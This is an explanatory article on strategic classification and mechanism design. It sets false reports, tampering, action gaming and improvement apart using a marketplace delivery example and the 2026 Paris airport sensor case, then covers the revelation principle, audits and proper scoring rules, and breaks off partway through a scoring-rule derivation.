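# Truthful Reporting and Action Gaming in Strategic Classification

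## False reports, tampering, gaming and improvement

Strategic classification is the study of scoring rules whose subjects know the rule and respond to it. Banks score loan applicants, universities score candidates, and review sites rank restaurants, and everyone being scored or ranked has a reason to change what the scorer sees. Some lie about the measurement, while others report it honestly but change their behavior to affect it. Either response can make a score worthless, and both fall under Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once somebody uses it as a target.

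Lying and changed behavior need different remedies, though. A hospital that turns away the sickest patients and then accurately reports its survival rate has made no false statement to penalize, while choosing a better statistic won't stop a hospital from making up its figures.

Terms vary by field. Here, the designer is whoever sets the rule for scoring agents, who may be people, firms or software. Other common names for the designer are principal, evaluator and learner. The goal is what the designer actually wants, and the metric is the measured quantity used in its place to score agents.

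### From action to score

An agent's action may change the state of the world. An instrument measures that state, someone (often the agent) reports the measurement, and the rule turns the report into a score. The goal is separate from this chain. The agent's actions affect it too, but the designer cannot observe it directly, or cannot observe it soon enough, and so uses a metric instead.

Suppose an online marketplace ranks its sellers by the share of their orders that arrive on time. Every parcel carries a tracker that logs when it reaches the buyer's address, and the seller's software forwards the logs. The marketplace wants buyers, wherever they live, to get their goods by the promised day. One seller handles 100 orders a month. It delivers 76 of its 80 orders to nearby towns on time, but only 10 of its 20 orders to remote villages, so its on-time rate is 86%. The seller wants a rate closer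 to 95%.

The easiest option may be to edit the timestamps of nine late parcels before forwarding the logs. This is a false report, meaning a statement about a measurement that differs from what the instrument measured. Leaving late parcels out of the file would also be a false report, since it withholds part of the measurement.

If the marketplace checks the logs, the seller can leave them unaltered and feed the trackers a fake location signal, so that the trackers record an arrival while the van is still on the road. This is tampering, in which the seller causes a false reading and then passes it on unchanged.

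The seller could instead mark its goods as out of stock for anyone in the villages. It then ships 80 parcels, 76 arrive on time, and the rate is 95%. Every tracker works and every timestamp is genuine, but the number of buyers who get a parcel on time has dropped from 86 to 76. This is action gaming, which is real behavior that changes the measured quantity without advancing the goal.

Finally, the seller can hire couriers for the village routes. If 18 of those 20 parcels then arrive on time, the seller's on-time rate is 94% and eight more buyers get their goods on the promised day. This is improvement, meaning real behavior that changes the measured quantity and advances the goal. The seller's rate is still one point lower than that of a rival that dropped the villages.

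| Way to move the score | Question that identifies it | In the marketplace |
|---|---|---|
| False report | Does the report differ from what the instrument read, or leave part of it out? | Editing timestamps |
| Tampering | Did someone make the instrument's reading differ from the state of the world? | Faking the tracker's location signal |
| Action gaming | Did real behavior move the measured quantity and leave the goal no better off? | Refusing village orders |
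| Improvement | Did real behavior move the measured quantity and advance the goal? | Hiring couriers |

An agent can do several of these at once. Records and instruments can show whether a report or a reading is false. Telling action gaming from improvement is much harder, because someone has to decide what the goal is and whoever judges the action has to know it. A marketplace that wanted its sellers to stick to routes they serve well would count refusing village orders as improvement. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020) count a response to the rule as improvement if it causes a positive change in the target variable. They add that "good" and "bad" here usually mean good or bad for whoever operates the system.

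### Hidden information and hidden action

Economists sort such problems by what the designer cannot see. Hidden information is a fact that the agent knows and the designer does not, such as what the tracker logged. Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer (2021), in *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification*, call this fact the agent's type. It could be a loan applicant's true finances or a student's true ability. A rule is incentive-compatible if each agent does best by reporting their type truthfully. Much of the theory covers only incentive-compatible rules because of a theorem called the revelation principle. Under the theorem's conditions, an incentive-compatible rule can achieve whatever any other rule achieves.

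Truthful reports are hard to get when the report decides a classification. In an auction, the hidden fact is how much each bidder wants the prize, so different bidders want different outcomes, whereas loan applicants all want the same outcome. As Zhang and colleagues point out, if any applicant could pose as any other, they would all make whichever claim brought the best terms, and the bank could not tell them apart. The bank can tell some applicants apart because not every applicant can make every claim. For example, a person deep in debt and without a job cannot pass for a wealthy one with a secure career.

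Hidden action is behavior that the designer cannot observe and can reward only through its observable effects. Insurance is the textbook case. The insurer sees claims but not how carefully the customer drives, and a customer with good cover may drive less carefully, which economists call moral hazard. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, built a model of scoring on a similar pattern. An agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several actions, with effort xⱼ going to action j. The designer sees only features, such as test scores, and each feature Fᵢ rises with a weighted sum of the efforts:

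Fᵢ = fᵢ(Σⱼ αⱼᵢ xⱼ)

The weight αⱼᵢ measures how much a unit of effort on action j contributes to feature i, and fᵢ is an increasing function with constant or diminishing returns. In the classroom example, studying raises both the test score and the homework score, cheating raises only the test score, and looking up answers online raises only the homework score. A teacher who could observe effort would reward studying, but one who sees only the two scores cannot be sure what mix of actions produced them.

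The marketplace has both false reports and gaming, and solving one problem doesn't solve the other. Suppose it finds a rule under which no seller gains by editing a log. The logs are then accurate, but the seller that stopped delivering to the villages truthfully reports 95%, and the villagers still get no parcels.

### The basic strategic classification game

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) introduced the standard model. Its opening example is the number of books in a household, which predicts how well a child does at school. Books are cheap, so a school that used this number to decide admissions would soon admit children whose parents had bought books that nobody reads.

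The game has two players, Jury (the designer) and Contestant (the agent). Jury moves first and publishes a classifier f, which assigns +1 (accept) or −1 (reject) to every possible set of features. Contestant has features x, knows f, and can change x to some other x′ at a cost c(x, x′). Contestant picks the x′ that maximizes

f(x′) − c(x, x′)

Going from rejection to acceptance raises f from −1 to +1, a gain of 2. An agent whom Jury would reject therefore moves only if it can reach an acceptable x′ at a cost below 2, and an agent whom Jury would already accept does not move. Jury can predict these responses and choose f accordingly.

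Suppose the marketplace gives a badge to every seller with an on-time rate of at least 90%. The badge raises a seller's payoff by 2, and each percentage point the seller adds to its rate lowers that payoff by 0.4. The seller at 86% needs four more points, which lower its payoff by 1.6, so it raises its rate and gets the badge. A seller at 84% needs six, which would lower its payoff by 2.4, more than the badge is worth, so it doesn't try.

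The formula doesn't depend on how the seller at 86% got its four points. The 1.6 may be the cost of forging timestamps, faking location signals, losing the village trade or hiring couriers, and the seller's calculation is the same in each case. The model can distinguish lying from acting only if it includes another variable, the true label, which is whether the seller deserves the badge. Hiring couriers changes the label along with x, so the badge is correct, while forging timestamps leaves the label unchanged, so the badge is a mistake.

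Hardt and colleagues assume that changing the features does not change the true label. They judge Jury by the probability that f(x′) equals h(x), the true label at the original features, so a household that acquires an attic full of books keeps its old label. In *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026) compare two definitions of error, with agents following the same best-response formula under both. The classical definition, which they note "implicitly assumes labels are immutable", counts the cases where f(x′) differs from y(x), the label at the old features. The improvement-aware definition counts the cases where f(x′) differs from y(x′), a label drawn afresh at the new features.

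The best cut-off depends on whether sellers forge or improve. If sellers only forge, the marketplace should raise its cut-off from 90% to 95%, because a seller can profitably add just under five points, so only those who started above 90% will reach it. If sellers respond by hiring couriers, the higher cut-off does harm, because a seller at 88% that would have paid 0.8 to reach 90% will not pay 2.8 to reach 95%, and its late parcels stay late. Shrivastava and colleagues prove that, for a single feature where a higher value always means a better chance of being qualified, the most accurate cut-off when labels can change is no lower than the one for agents who do not respond, and no higher than the one for agents who respond without changing their labels.

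Their alternative assumes that agents who move to x′ are as likely to be qualified as agents who started there. This is plausible when agents move by taking courses or job training, but wrong when they forge a timestamp. Any real population of sellers will contain some who improve and some who forge. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, account for this by letting each agent manipulate, improve or do nothing. Only improvement changes the true label, by making the agent qualified. Each option has its own cost and its own odds of raising the score. They assume that improvement costs at least as much as manipulation but tends to raise the score further, so neither is the obvious choice.

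Asking whether the label changes is enough to identify improvement, but not to distinguish false reports, tampering and action gaming from one another. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh class opening credit lines, cosmetic edits to a resume and cheating on tests all as manipulation, which is reasonable if the only question is whom to accept. A designer who wants to stop the behavior needs the finer distinctions. For example, comparing the forwarded logs with the trackers' own memory will expose an edited timestamp but not a fake location signal, and it won't help in the case of the villages.

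### "Misreport" and "effort" in the literature

Because one formula covers both lying and acting, researchers have chosen freely how to describe the agent's move. Chen, Liu and Podimata (2020), in *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers*, write of agents who "misreport" within a fixed distance of their true datapoint while the label stays the same. Their running example is a spammer who rewrites an email to get it past a filter. But the spammer really sends the rewritten email, and the filter reads it correctly. This "misreport" is action gaming, because the spammer has made no false statement about a measurement.

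Papers on strategic classification often use the language of reporting, even for real actions. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (2026) describes the field as work in which "agents report information". Zhang and colleagues gloss "misreport" as "successfully imitate", which could mean either a lie or a performance. Podimata's survey, *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), gives examples that are all real acts, such as opening extra credit accounts or switching schools to get a better class rank, but in its formal protocol the agent "reports" the changed features, and the survey later calls them a misreport. Even Shrivastava and colleagues, who study genuine improvement, define the new features as what the agent "reports".

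Kleinberg and Raghavan use the word "effort" instead, which is just as broad because it covers cheating as well as studying. They also discuss a restaurant that wants a better rank on a review site, where rank depends on ratings and on how many users visit. The restaurant can pay people to write glowing reviews, pay people to visit, or improve the restaurant itself. The paid reviews look like false reports. Hiring visitors is action gaming, because the visits really happen. In the model, all three are ways to use effort.

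Researchers also disagree about what "strategic classification" covers. Hardt and colleagues define gaming as conduct that is "not dishonest or against the rules", which excludes lying, although their formula does not exclude it. *PAC Learning with Improvements* (2025) uses "strategic classification" only for actions that "do not truly improve the agent's quality", whereas Podimata uses it for the whole area, including improvement.

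The verb a paper uses for what agents do, such as "misreport", is a poor guide to where its results apply. Anyone who wants to use a result needs to check whether the model evaluates the label at the old features or the new ones, and whether its cost function resembles what agents actually face. A theorem about "misreports" may hold for sellers who refuse village orders, but a remedy that works by catching false statements will not work on those sellers.

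### The Paris airport sensor

Readings from a weather station outside Paris in April 2026 present a borderline case. Polymarket, an online betting platform, was taking bets on each day's highest temperature in Paris. It settled them using readings from a station at Charles de Gaulle airport run by Météo-France, the national weather service. On the evenings of 6 and 15 April, the temperature reading there jumped by 4°C and 5°C respectively, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). On 15 April it had reached 18.8°C in the late afternoon and begun to fall, then rose from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes while the humidity fell sharply. The contracts for the two days drew about $1.4 million in total, each with more than double the usual volume.

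The bets paid out, and one trader who had put $119 on an unexpectedly warm 15 April made a profit of $21,398, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). The article also cites an analysis by the firm Bubblemaps that found no similar temperature spike at any other station in the area. Météo-France inspected the station and filed a complaint with the airport police for tampering with an automated data processing system. It told the news site DL News that the complaint was based on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments" and on the sensor data. Polymarket switched its Paris bets to the station at Le Bourget airport on 19 April, but it neither canceled the disputed contracts nor refunded anyone, according to Mealha's *Hair dryer trick behind €25,000 win?* (2026).

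The readings, payouts and complaint are established, but the tampering is an allegation with good circumstantial support. The hair dryer in the headlines came from speculation on internet forums, where the other theory was a cigarette lighter. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim noted in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* that nobody had confirmed the exact cause. The April coverage connects bettors to the sensor only through the timing and size of their bets.

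Suppose someone did warm the sensor. Météo-France then honestly published what its instrument registered, so rewarding honest reporting would not have helped. Whether the warming was tampering or action gaming depends on what the thermometer is supposed to measure. If it is the temperature of the air touching the sensor, the reading was correct, and whoever heated that air gamed the measurement through a real act that changed the measured quantity. If it is the temperature of the open air at the airport, the reading was wrong and the act was tampering.

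Open air is the sensible choice, since the contracts concerned the weather in Paris and pilots use the same readings for takeoff and landing, but the physics of the thermometer doesn't require it. The method of interference would matter too. Mealha mentions that investigators were considering digital as well as physical interference, and an intruder who altered the figure after the sensor registered it would have produced a false report.

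The marketplace could face the same ambiguity if a seller sent the tracker ahead by express and shipped the goods a week later. This is gaming by action if the metric is when trackers arrive, since the tracker works correctly, but tampering if the metric is when goods arrive, since the seller has taken the instrument off the parcel. The marketplace has to decide which arrival time its log is meant to measure before it can tell whether it needs a tracker that is harder to detach or a different metric.

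## Making truthful reporting the best strategy

The marketplace relies on sellers to forward their own delivery logs, which they may profit by falsifying. It could guess how much each seller exaggerates and correct for that, or it could find a rule under which sellers gain nothing by exaggerating.

### The revelation principle

By the revelation principle, for any rule a designer could choose, there is a truthful rule that gives the same results. This holds even for rules that rely on lies, such as a cut-off set high in the expectation that everybody will exaggerate. The designer can therefore consider only truthful rules.

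The proof works by simulation. Let g be any rule that turns messages into outcomes, and let m(t) be the best message for an agent of type t to send, whether or not it is true. The designer replaces g with a rule that asks for the agent's type and gives the outcome g(m(t)) when the answer is t. An honest agent of type t gets the same outcome as before. If it claims to be type s, it gets g(m(s)). It could have gotten that outcome under the old rule by sending m(s), but m(t) was its best message, so it gains nothing by lying.

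In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays their own bid, a bidder who values a painting at $100 and faces one rival might do best to bid $50. The auctioneer can ask both bidders what the painting is worth to them and enter half of each answer as that person's bid. The same person wins at the same price, and neither bidder has a reason to understate the painting's value to them.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007), in its background paper for that year's economics prize, traces the first version of the revelation principle to Gibbard in 1973. According to the Academy, economists use the principle by finding the best truthful rule, a well-defined mathematical task, and then translating it back into a more realistic institution.

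When several agents report at once, the revelation principle guarantees only that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that no agent gains by being the only one to lie. There may be other equilibria. In an example from Whitmeyer (2026), *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, two agents each lose a point if exactly one of them lies, so both telling the truth is an equilibrium, but so is both lying. Whitmeyer proves that a designer can rely on the principle in every setting only by assuming that agents will play the equilibrium the designer likes best. The designer can avoid this problem by using payments, if they can be set freely and each agent's payoff is the value of the outcome plus or minus the payment. There is then a rule whose only equilibrium is truthful and whose results are as close as the designer likes to the original ones.

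### When some lies are impossible

The simulation proof assumes that an agent of type t could have sent m(s), the message that suits type s. This holds in an auction, where anyone can bid any amount, but not for loan applicants, because some of them cannot make certain claims. Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, were the first to study settings where the messages available to an agent depend on the agent's true type, and they worked out when the revelation principle still holds.

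A case with three types shows how it can fail. Suppose A can pass as B, and B can pass as C, but A cannot pass as C. All three want to be accepted, but the designer wants to accept only B and C.

| True type | Can report | Designer wants to | If reports of B and C both succeed | If only reports of C succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A or B | Reject | Gets in by reporting B | Stays out |
| B | B or C | Accept | Gets in | Gets in by reporting C |
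| C | C | Accept | Gets in | Gets in |

Accepting only those who report C gives the designer the right result, but B has to lie to get in. No truthful rule can match this result. A truthful rule must give A no reason to report B, so if it accepts B, it must also accept A. The best truthful rule accepts everyone, which is wrong about one agent in three if the types are equally common.

Simulation fails when A can pass as B and B can pass as C, but A cannot pass as C. To make B's lie unnecessary, the designer would treat a report of B as a report of C. A could then benefit by reporting B. If A could pass as C, it would already have got in under the old rule, and the new rule would change nothing. The revelation principle therefore needs the relation "can pass as" to be transitive, meaning that whoever can pass as B can also pass as anyone B can pass as. Zhang and colleagues note that when all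 types want the same outcome, the principle holds if and only if the relation is transitive.

Some real restrictions on misreporting are transitive. For example, a person can claim to have arrived later than they did, but not earlier, so someone who can pass for a noon arrival can also pass for anything a noon arrival can. Exaggeration within limits is not transitive. On the marketplace, where the badge is worth 2 and each forged percentage point costs 0.4, a seller can profitably add just under five points. A seller at 86% can pass as one at 90%, who can pass as one at 94%, but the first seller cannot profitably claim 94%. The 95% cut-off that suits a population of forgers therefore corresponds to accepting only C. It gives badges to the right sellers only if a seller who truly achieves 92% forges three more points.

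A seller at 92% who is honest, or who doesn't know how to game the rule, gets no badge. Zhang and Conitzer (2021), in *Incentive-Aware PAC Learning*, raise this as a fairness concern, since vulnerable communities often don't know that strategic behavior helps or how to engage in it. A rule that depends on agents lying effectively may lose its theoretical advantage when some of them are scrupulous or badly informed.

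Such rules are also hard to find. Zhang and colleagues prove that when the revelation principle fails, finding the best rule is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows polynomially with its size. This holds even when the only outcomes are accept and reject and all agents want the same one. The best deterministic truthful rule, however, is easy to compute if all agents rank the outcomes alike. A designer facing a non-transitive relation can therefore use a truthful rule that may be much worse than the best rule, or search for a better rule with no guarantee of finding it.

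The problem also arises in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (2025), where the true state of the world limits the moves open to each debater. The paper connects this to AI safety via debate, a framework for keeping highly capable AI systems safe.

All of these results assume that the agent's type and the list of types it can pass as are fixed, and that the designer knows the list.

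### Truthful classifiers and withheld data

For a classifier that accepts (1) or rejects (0), truthfulness is a simple condition. Write x → x′ if an agent with features x can present them as x′. A classifier f is truthful if

f(x) ≥ f(x′) whenever x → x′

so that no agent can get a better result by presenting other features than its own.

*Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues, 2021) applies this to false reports that only leave something out. American colleges ask for a score from at least one of two admission tests, the SAT and the ACT. An applicant who takes both and does badly on one can send only the other, and the college cannot distinguish that applicant from somebody who took a single test. If everyone had taken both, the college could reject any incomplete application, but some applicants have only one score to report.

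In their example, each score is high or low. The college would ideally accept applicants with two high scores, with a high SAT and a low ACT, or with a high score on the only test they took, and reject those with a low SAT and a high ACT. But applicants in that last group can hide their SAT score, and they have a reason to do so unless the college treats them the same as applicants who took only the ACT and did well. With the frequencies in the example, the most accurate choice is to reject both groups, so applicants who took only the ACT and did well are rejected because others could hide a low SAT.

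Hiding features is transitive, because someone who has hidden one score can go on to hide another. The revelation principle therefore holds, and a college loses no accuracy by considering only truthful classifiers. Krishnaswamy and colleagues offer three ways to build one:

- MINCUT divides all possible applications into accepted and rejected ones. Each application on the wrong side adds to the cost, and dividing a pair in a way that would reward concealment costs an infinite amount. Finding the cheapest division is a standard problem with fast solutions.
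- HILL-CLIMBING trains several ordinary classifiers, each of which requires a particular set of features, and accepts anyone who passes at least one of them. Hiding a feature can only reduce the number of classifiers an applicant might pass.
- IC-LR is a form of logistic regression, which scores applicants on a weighted sum of their features. It keeps every feature value and every weight at zero or above and counts a missing feature as zero, so hiding one never raises the score. A feature that counts against the applicant, such as debt, can go in upside down, as the amount by which debt falls short of some maximum.

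They tested these on credit data from four countries, balanced so that guessing would be right about half the time. They deleted a fifth of the values at random to imitate data that was really missing, then let simulated applicants hide any values they benefited from hiding. The comparison below is between IC-LR and an ordinary logistic regression that fills each gap with the average or most common value. Both used all the features, with numerical ones sorted into categories.

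| Accuracy | Ordinary, nobody hides anything | Ordinary, applicants hide features | IC-LR, in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 80.9% | 72.3% | 80.5% |
| Germany | 65.9% | 55.4% | 65.3% |
| Poland | 78.3% | 50.3% | 77.3% |
| Taiwan | 69.7% | 50.1% | 66.7% |

Ensuring truthfulness lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 3 percentage points when nobody hid anything, while concealment made the ordinary classifier no better than guessing on the Polish and Taiwanese data. But with only four features, left unsorted, the ordinary classifier did about as well as HILL-CLIMBING on the Australian and Polish data even when applicants hid things. The values it filled in for hidden features happened to count against applicants, so they had little to gain by hiding anything.

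The tests used simulated applicants who responded perfectly, so the figures for the ordinary classifier describe a worst case. The methods treat true feature values as fixed and let agents hide them but not alter them. They also need training data from people who had no reason to hide anything, which a college that has used test scores for years may not have.

### Learning from past data

Zhang and Conitzer study settings where a designer must learn the rule from examples and agents can misreport in any given pattern, including non-transitive ones. They show that the usual method, choosing the classifier that makes the fewest errors on past data, can fail badly. In their example, a feature has three possible values. Half the population has x₁ and deserves rejection, half has x₂ and deserves acceptance, and nobody has x₃. An agent at x₁ can report x₂, and an agent at x₂ can report x₃. The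 usual method learns to accept x₂ and reject x₁, which fits the past data perfectly. Once the rule is in force, everyone at x₁ reports x₂, so the rule wrongly accepts half the population.

Accepting only x₃ would have classified everyone correctly, although x₃ never appears in the data. To address this, Zhang and Conitzer replace each past example with the best report that person could have made, then choose the classifier with the fewest errors on the altered data. This method can find the rule that accepts only x₃. A designer who insisted on a truthful classifier could not use that rule and would be wrong about at least half the population, no better than a designer who ignored strategic behavior.

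However, requiring truthfulness rules out so many classifiers that learning becomes possible with no other restriction. Without this requirement, a learner who considers every possible classifier can normally fit any sample perfectly and learn nothing about new cases. The number of examples needed to learn a truthful classifier depends on the size of the largest set of feature values in which none can be misreported as another, even through a chain of intermediate misreports.

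In one example, a bank sees customers' savings balances, and customers can hide money but cannot invent it. Anyone can therefore pass as a person with less savings, so the largest group in which nobody can pass as anybody else has one member. Every truthful classifier is a cut-off that accepts people with savings above some level. Learning a cut-off whose error rate is within ε of the best cut-off's, with probability 1 − δ, takes a number of examples proportional to log(1/δ)/ε². Restricting the bank to cut-offs does no harm if it wants savings as collateral for a loan. If the product is meant for people with little money, no rule can accept only them, because everybody richer can pose as poor.

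These results assume that past examples are honest and that the designer knows who can pass as whom. Without that knowledge, the designer cannot work out anyone's best report.

### When lies have a price

Lies can also be costly, rather than free or impossible. Kephart and Conitzer (2021), in *The Revelation Principle for Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs*, extend the conditions for the revelation principle to this case. Kephart (2017), in a thesis with the same title, illustrates the problem with a buyer who inspects crates of fresh, decent or rotten produce and wants to accept the fresh and decent ones. A sale is worth 20 to the seller, who can use dyes and scents to improve a crate's appearance. Making a crate look one grade better costs 10, and making a rotten one look fresh costs 30.

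If the buyer accepts anything that looks decent or better, the seller will spend 10 to disguise a rotten crate and come out 10 ahead. If the buyer accepts only what looks fresh, disguising a rotten crate costs more than the sale is worth, but disguising a decent one is still profitable. The buyer then gets every fresh and decent crate and no rotten ones, but the decent ones have been dyed to look fresh. No rule based on appearance alone can get the buyer the same crates undisguised.

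What matters is how the cost of one big lie compares with the cost of two smaller ones. Write c(a, b) for what it costs type a to pass as type b. If the designer can adjust payments, but must leave every type as well off as before, Kephart proves that the revelation principle holds exactly when

c(a, x) ≤ c(a, b) + c(b, x)

for all types a, b and x. This is the triangle inequality, under which a direct lie never costs more than a lie in two stages. The produce costs violate it, since 30 is more than 10 + 10. If the designer cannot adjust payments at all, the condition is much stricter. Whenever b can pass as x at any finite cost, passing as b must cost a at least as much as passing as x.

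The cost of forging delivery times on the marketplace satisfies the triangle inequality, because each point costs 0.4 whether the seller forges the points all at once or in steps. The 95% cut-off therefore has a truthful equivalent, provided that the marketplace can charge fees. The marketplace can offer the badge from 90% upwards and charge 0.4 for each point by which the reported rate falls short of 95%. A seller at 92% used to spend 1.2 on forging three points. It now reports 92% and pays a fee of 1.2. Claiming 95% would save the fee but cost 1.2 in forgery, so the seller is indifferent, and theorists usually assume that indifferent agents tell the truth. A seller at 86% who claimed 90% would spend 1.6 on forgery and 2 on the fee, for a badge worth 2. The same sellers get badges as before, the logs are accurate, and the money that sellers spent on forgery goes to the marketplace.

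Some economists preserve the revelation principle by redefining what counts as a report. The agent first states its type, at no cost, and the designer then tells it what evidence to present, which may be forged. Kephart accepts that the principle holds in this sense, but objects that it doesn't help the designer with the NP-hard part of the problem, which is working out what evidence each type should present. *Score-based mechanisms* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2024) redefines reports in this way. In its framework, each agent can present its natural score for free and any other score at a cost, and the best rule may request a falsified score. The paper's examples of manipulation include parents who give a false address to get a school place, which is false reporting, and doctors who escalate treatment to move a patient up an organ waiting list, which is action gaming because the treatment really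 takes place.

Results on reporting costs treat each agent's type and the cost of each lie as fixed. A designer can rarely look up these costs, and the fee above would fail if forging a point cost 0.2 instead of 0.4.

### Audits

A designer who can check reports can make lying less worthwhile, even if the checks are inconclusive or don't cover every claim. Ball and Kattwinkel (2025), in *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design*, model tests that each type passes with some probability. Ceppi, Kash and Frongillo (2019), in *Partial Verification as a Substitute for Money*, show that a designer who cannot use payments needs verification only to rule out false claims that the agent would gain from making.

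For an audit to deter a lie, the expected penalty has to be at least as large as the gain. Suppose a badge is worth $2,000 a month to a seller, and a seller whose forged log comes to light loses the badge and pays a fine of $6,000. If the marketplace audits a fraction p of the logs, and an audit always finds a forgery, forging brings in

(1 − p) × 2,000 − p × 6,000 = 2,000 − 8,000p

which is positive until p reaches 25%. With a fine of $18,000, auditing one log in ten would be enough.

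Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik (2020), in *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification*, ask whom to audit when resources allow only B audits. They set the value of the benefit to 1 and the fine to c, so a lie that secures the benefit has an expected value of 1 − (1 + c)p, where p is the probability of an audit. Without audits, a deterministic scoring rule can make truthful reporting the best strategy only if it ignores self-reported features.

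When everyone above a threshold gets the benefit, the designer's best policy is to skip reports that must be true, audit any that must be false, and spread the remaining audits evenly over the suspicious ones. A report is suspicious if it is above the threshold but the agent might really be below it. The audits should be even because every lie that gets an agent over the threshold earns the same benefit, so if the designer audited some claims less often, liars would make those claims.

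Suppose a marketplace can run 20 audits a month and 100 sellers report rates that earn a badge. Random audits catch a forger 20% of the time, and forging is worth $400. If buyers' receipts independently confirm the rates of 30 sellers, the same 20 audits cover 29% of the other 70, and a forger expects to lose about $286. The marketplace has deterred forgery without more audits by not auditing reports that receipts already confirm. However, identifying the reports that must be true can be computationally hard, and the best policy is easy to compute only when identifying those reports is easy.

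The problem is harder when only the k best-scoring agents get the benefit, because what an agent gains by lying then depends on what everyone else reports. Finding the best audit policy is NP-hard even with four agents. Estornell and colleagues show that auditing B of the k winners at random leaves an incentive to lie that is at most 1 − (1 + c)B/k above the smallest achievable, where c is the fine as a multiple of the benefit. With 50 places, ten audits and a fine of three times the benefit, the difference is at most a fifth of the benefit's value.

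Their analysis assumes that everyone else is honest when one agent decides whether to lie. The marketplace's audits would be less effective if many sellers forged together. If 40 more sellers began claiming badge-winning rates, the 20 audits would be spread across 110 suspicious reports, each forger would face an 18% chance of an audit, and forging would again be worth about $545. Honesty and widespread forgery can therefore both be stable under the same policy.

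Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, judge an audit policy by its worst equilibrium. One of their examples is Supplemental Security Income, an American benefit for people with less than $2,000 in countable assets. In their model, an agent who lies can expect the payment for the false claim minus the penalty times the probability of an audit. The best lie has the same expected value for every agent, so agents tell the truth if their honest payment is higher than that value and lie otherwise. The designer's best policy may leave some agents lying, because deterring the last few can cost more in audits than it saves.

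Real penalties imply different audit rates. Das and colleagues cite Chinese fines for unlicensed exports, which are five to ten times the illicit turnover. If the exporter stands to gain the whole turnover and lose only the fine, inspecting 10% to 20% of exports is enough to deter cheating. In Virginia, a driver who evades a toll owes the toll plus a fee of up to $100, so at the maximum fee the state needs to catch about one in 20 drivers who evade a $5 toll.

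Audit models generally assume that the true features are fixed, that an inspection reveals them, and that the designer can collect the penalty. Measuring how well audits deter people in practice requires field trials.

### When agents control only the label

Sometimes the agents supply the data and care about the model the designer fits to it. In strategyproof linear regression, each agent has public features that it cannot manipulate and reports a private number, called the label. The designer fits a line or plane to the reported points. *Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions* (2018) defines a method as strategyproof if no agent can do better by misreporting its label, whatever the others report.

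The simplest case has no features. Three branches of a company report monthly sales of 10, 20 and 60, and head office sets a single target that each branch wants as close as possible to its own figure. If head office uses the average, the target is 30, and the largest branch can raise it to 60 by reporting sales of 150. If head office uses the median, the target is 20. The largest branch cannot raise it by exaggerating, and reporting less than 20 would move the target further from 60.

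The median is less accurate than the average, with squared errors that add up to 1,700 rather than 1,400, and the difference can be greater in problems with many features. According to *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression* (2026), earlier work had shown only that the best deterministic strategyproof method's worst-case squared error was between 2 and *n* times that of ordinary regression, where *n* is the number of agents. The paper closes this gap with a guarantee that no strategyproof method can improve on, even one that chooses at random among strategyproof rules.

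Strategyproof regression doesn't require payments, audits or knowledge of what agents are likely to report, but it assumes that everything about an agent except one reported number is public and unalterable. It also protects only against agents acting alone, so a group may still gain by misreporting together. If the private number is a belief about a future event, designers instead use proper scoring rules, whose expected payment is highest for an honest forecast.

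### When agents can also change what they report

Almost all of this theory assumes that the agent's true features are fixed before the agent reports them. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) extends the revelation principle to agents who both report and act, but notes that the principle concerns private information, not whether the designer can observe actions.

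*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) lets agents choose between faking a feature and improving it. In its example, a rejected loan applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6, fake their income for 0.3 or fake their assets for 0.2. Being caught leaves the applicant 2 worse off than being accepted. If the lender detects 5% of fakes, the expected penalty adds 0.1 to the cost of each, and faking assets still has the lowest cost, at 0.3. At 40% detection, faking income costs 1.1 and faking assets costs 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential.

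The lender could achieve the same result with less detection. Faking assets no longer benefits applicants once the chance of detection reaches 20%, and faking income no longer does at 15%. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that raising detection further does harm, because audits sometimes accuse honest people. They also find that applicants respond only to the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty, but that a lender that isn't harmed by false accusations prefers rare detection with severe penalties, while a planner concerned with everyone's welfare prefers frequent detection with mild ones.

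In their model, an agent can only improve honestly, give up, or fake a feature in a way that an inspection can detect. The marketplace's sellers can also get the badge by refusing village orders. Suppose that forging logs costs the seller at 86% 0.3, refusing village orders costs it 0.8 in lost trade, and hiring couriers costs 1.2. Without audits, the seller forges. Audits with an expected penalty of 1 raise the cost of forging to 1.3, so refusing village orders becomes its cheapest way to get the badge. Auditing the logs can't make refusing orders more expensive, and the villagers are worse off than when the seller was forging.

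## Why an honest forecaster may still change the event

With audits, the seller at 86% kept honest logs but still had a reason to abandon the villages. The problem is clearer in forecasting, where a designer can make honest reporting the forecaster's best strategy without any audits, but the forecaster can still change the event.

Suppose the marketplace is building a parcel depot and wants to know how likely the depot is to open by 1 December. The site manager can estimate this best, but can also speed up or delay the work.

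### Proper scoring rules

A proper scoring rule, under which an honest forecast has the highest expected payment, is strictly proper if every other forecast has a lower one. The quadratic score is a common example. Let q be the reported probability, and let o be 1 if the depot opens on time and 0 if it doesn't. The payment is

1 − (o − q)²

If the manager believes the probability is p, the expected payment works out as

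1 − p(1 − p) − (p − q)²

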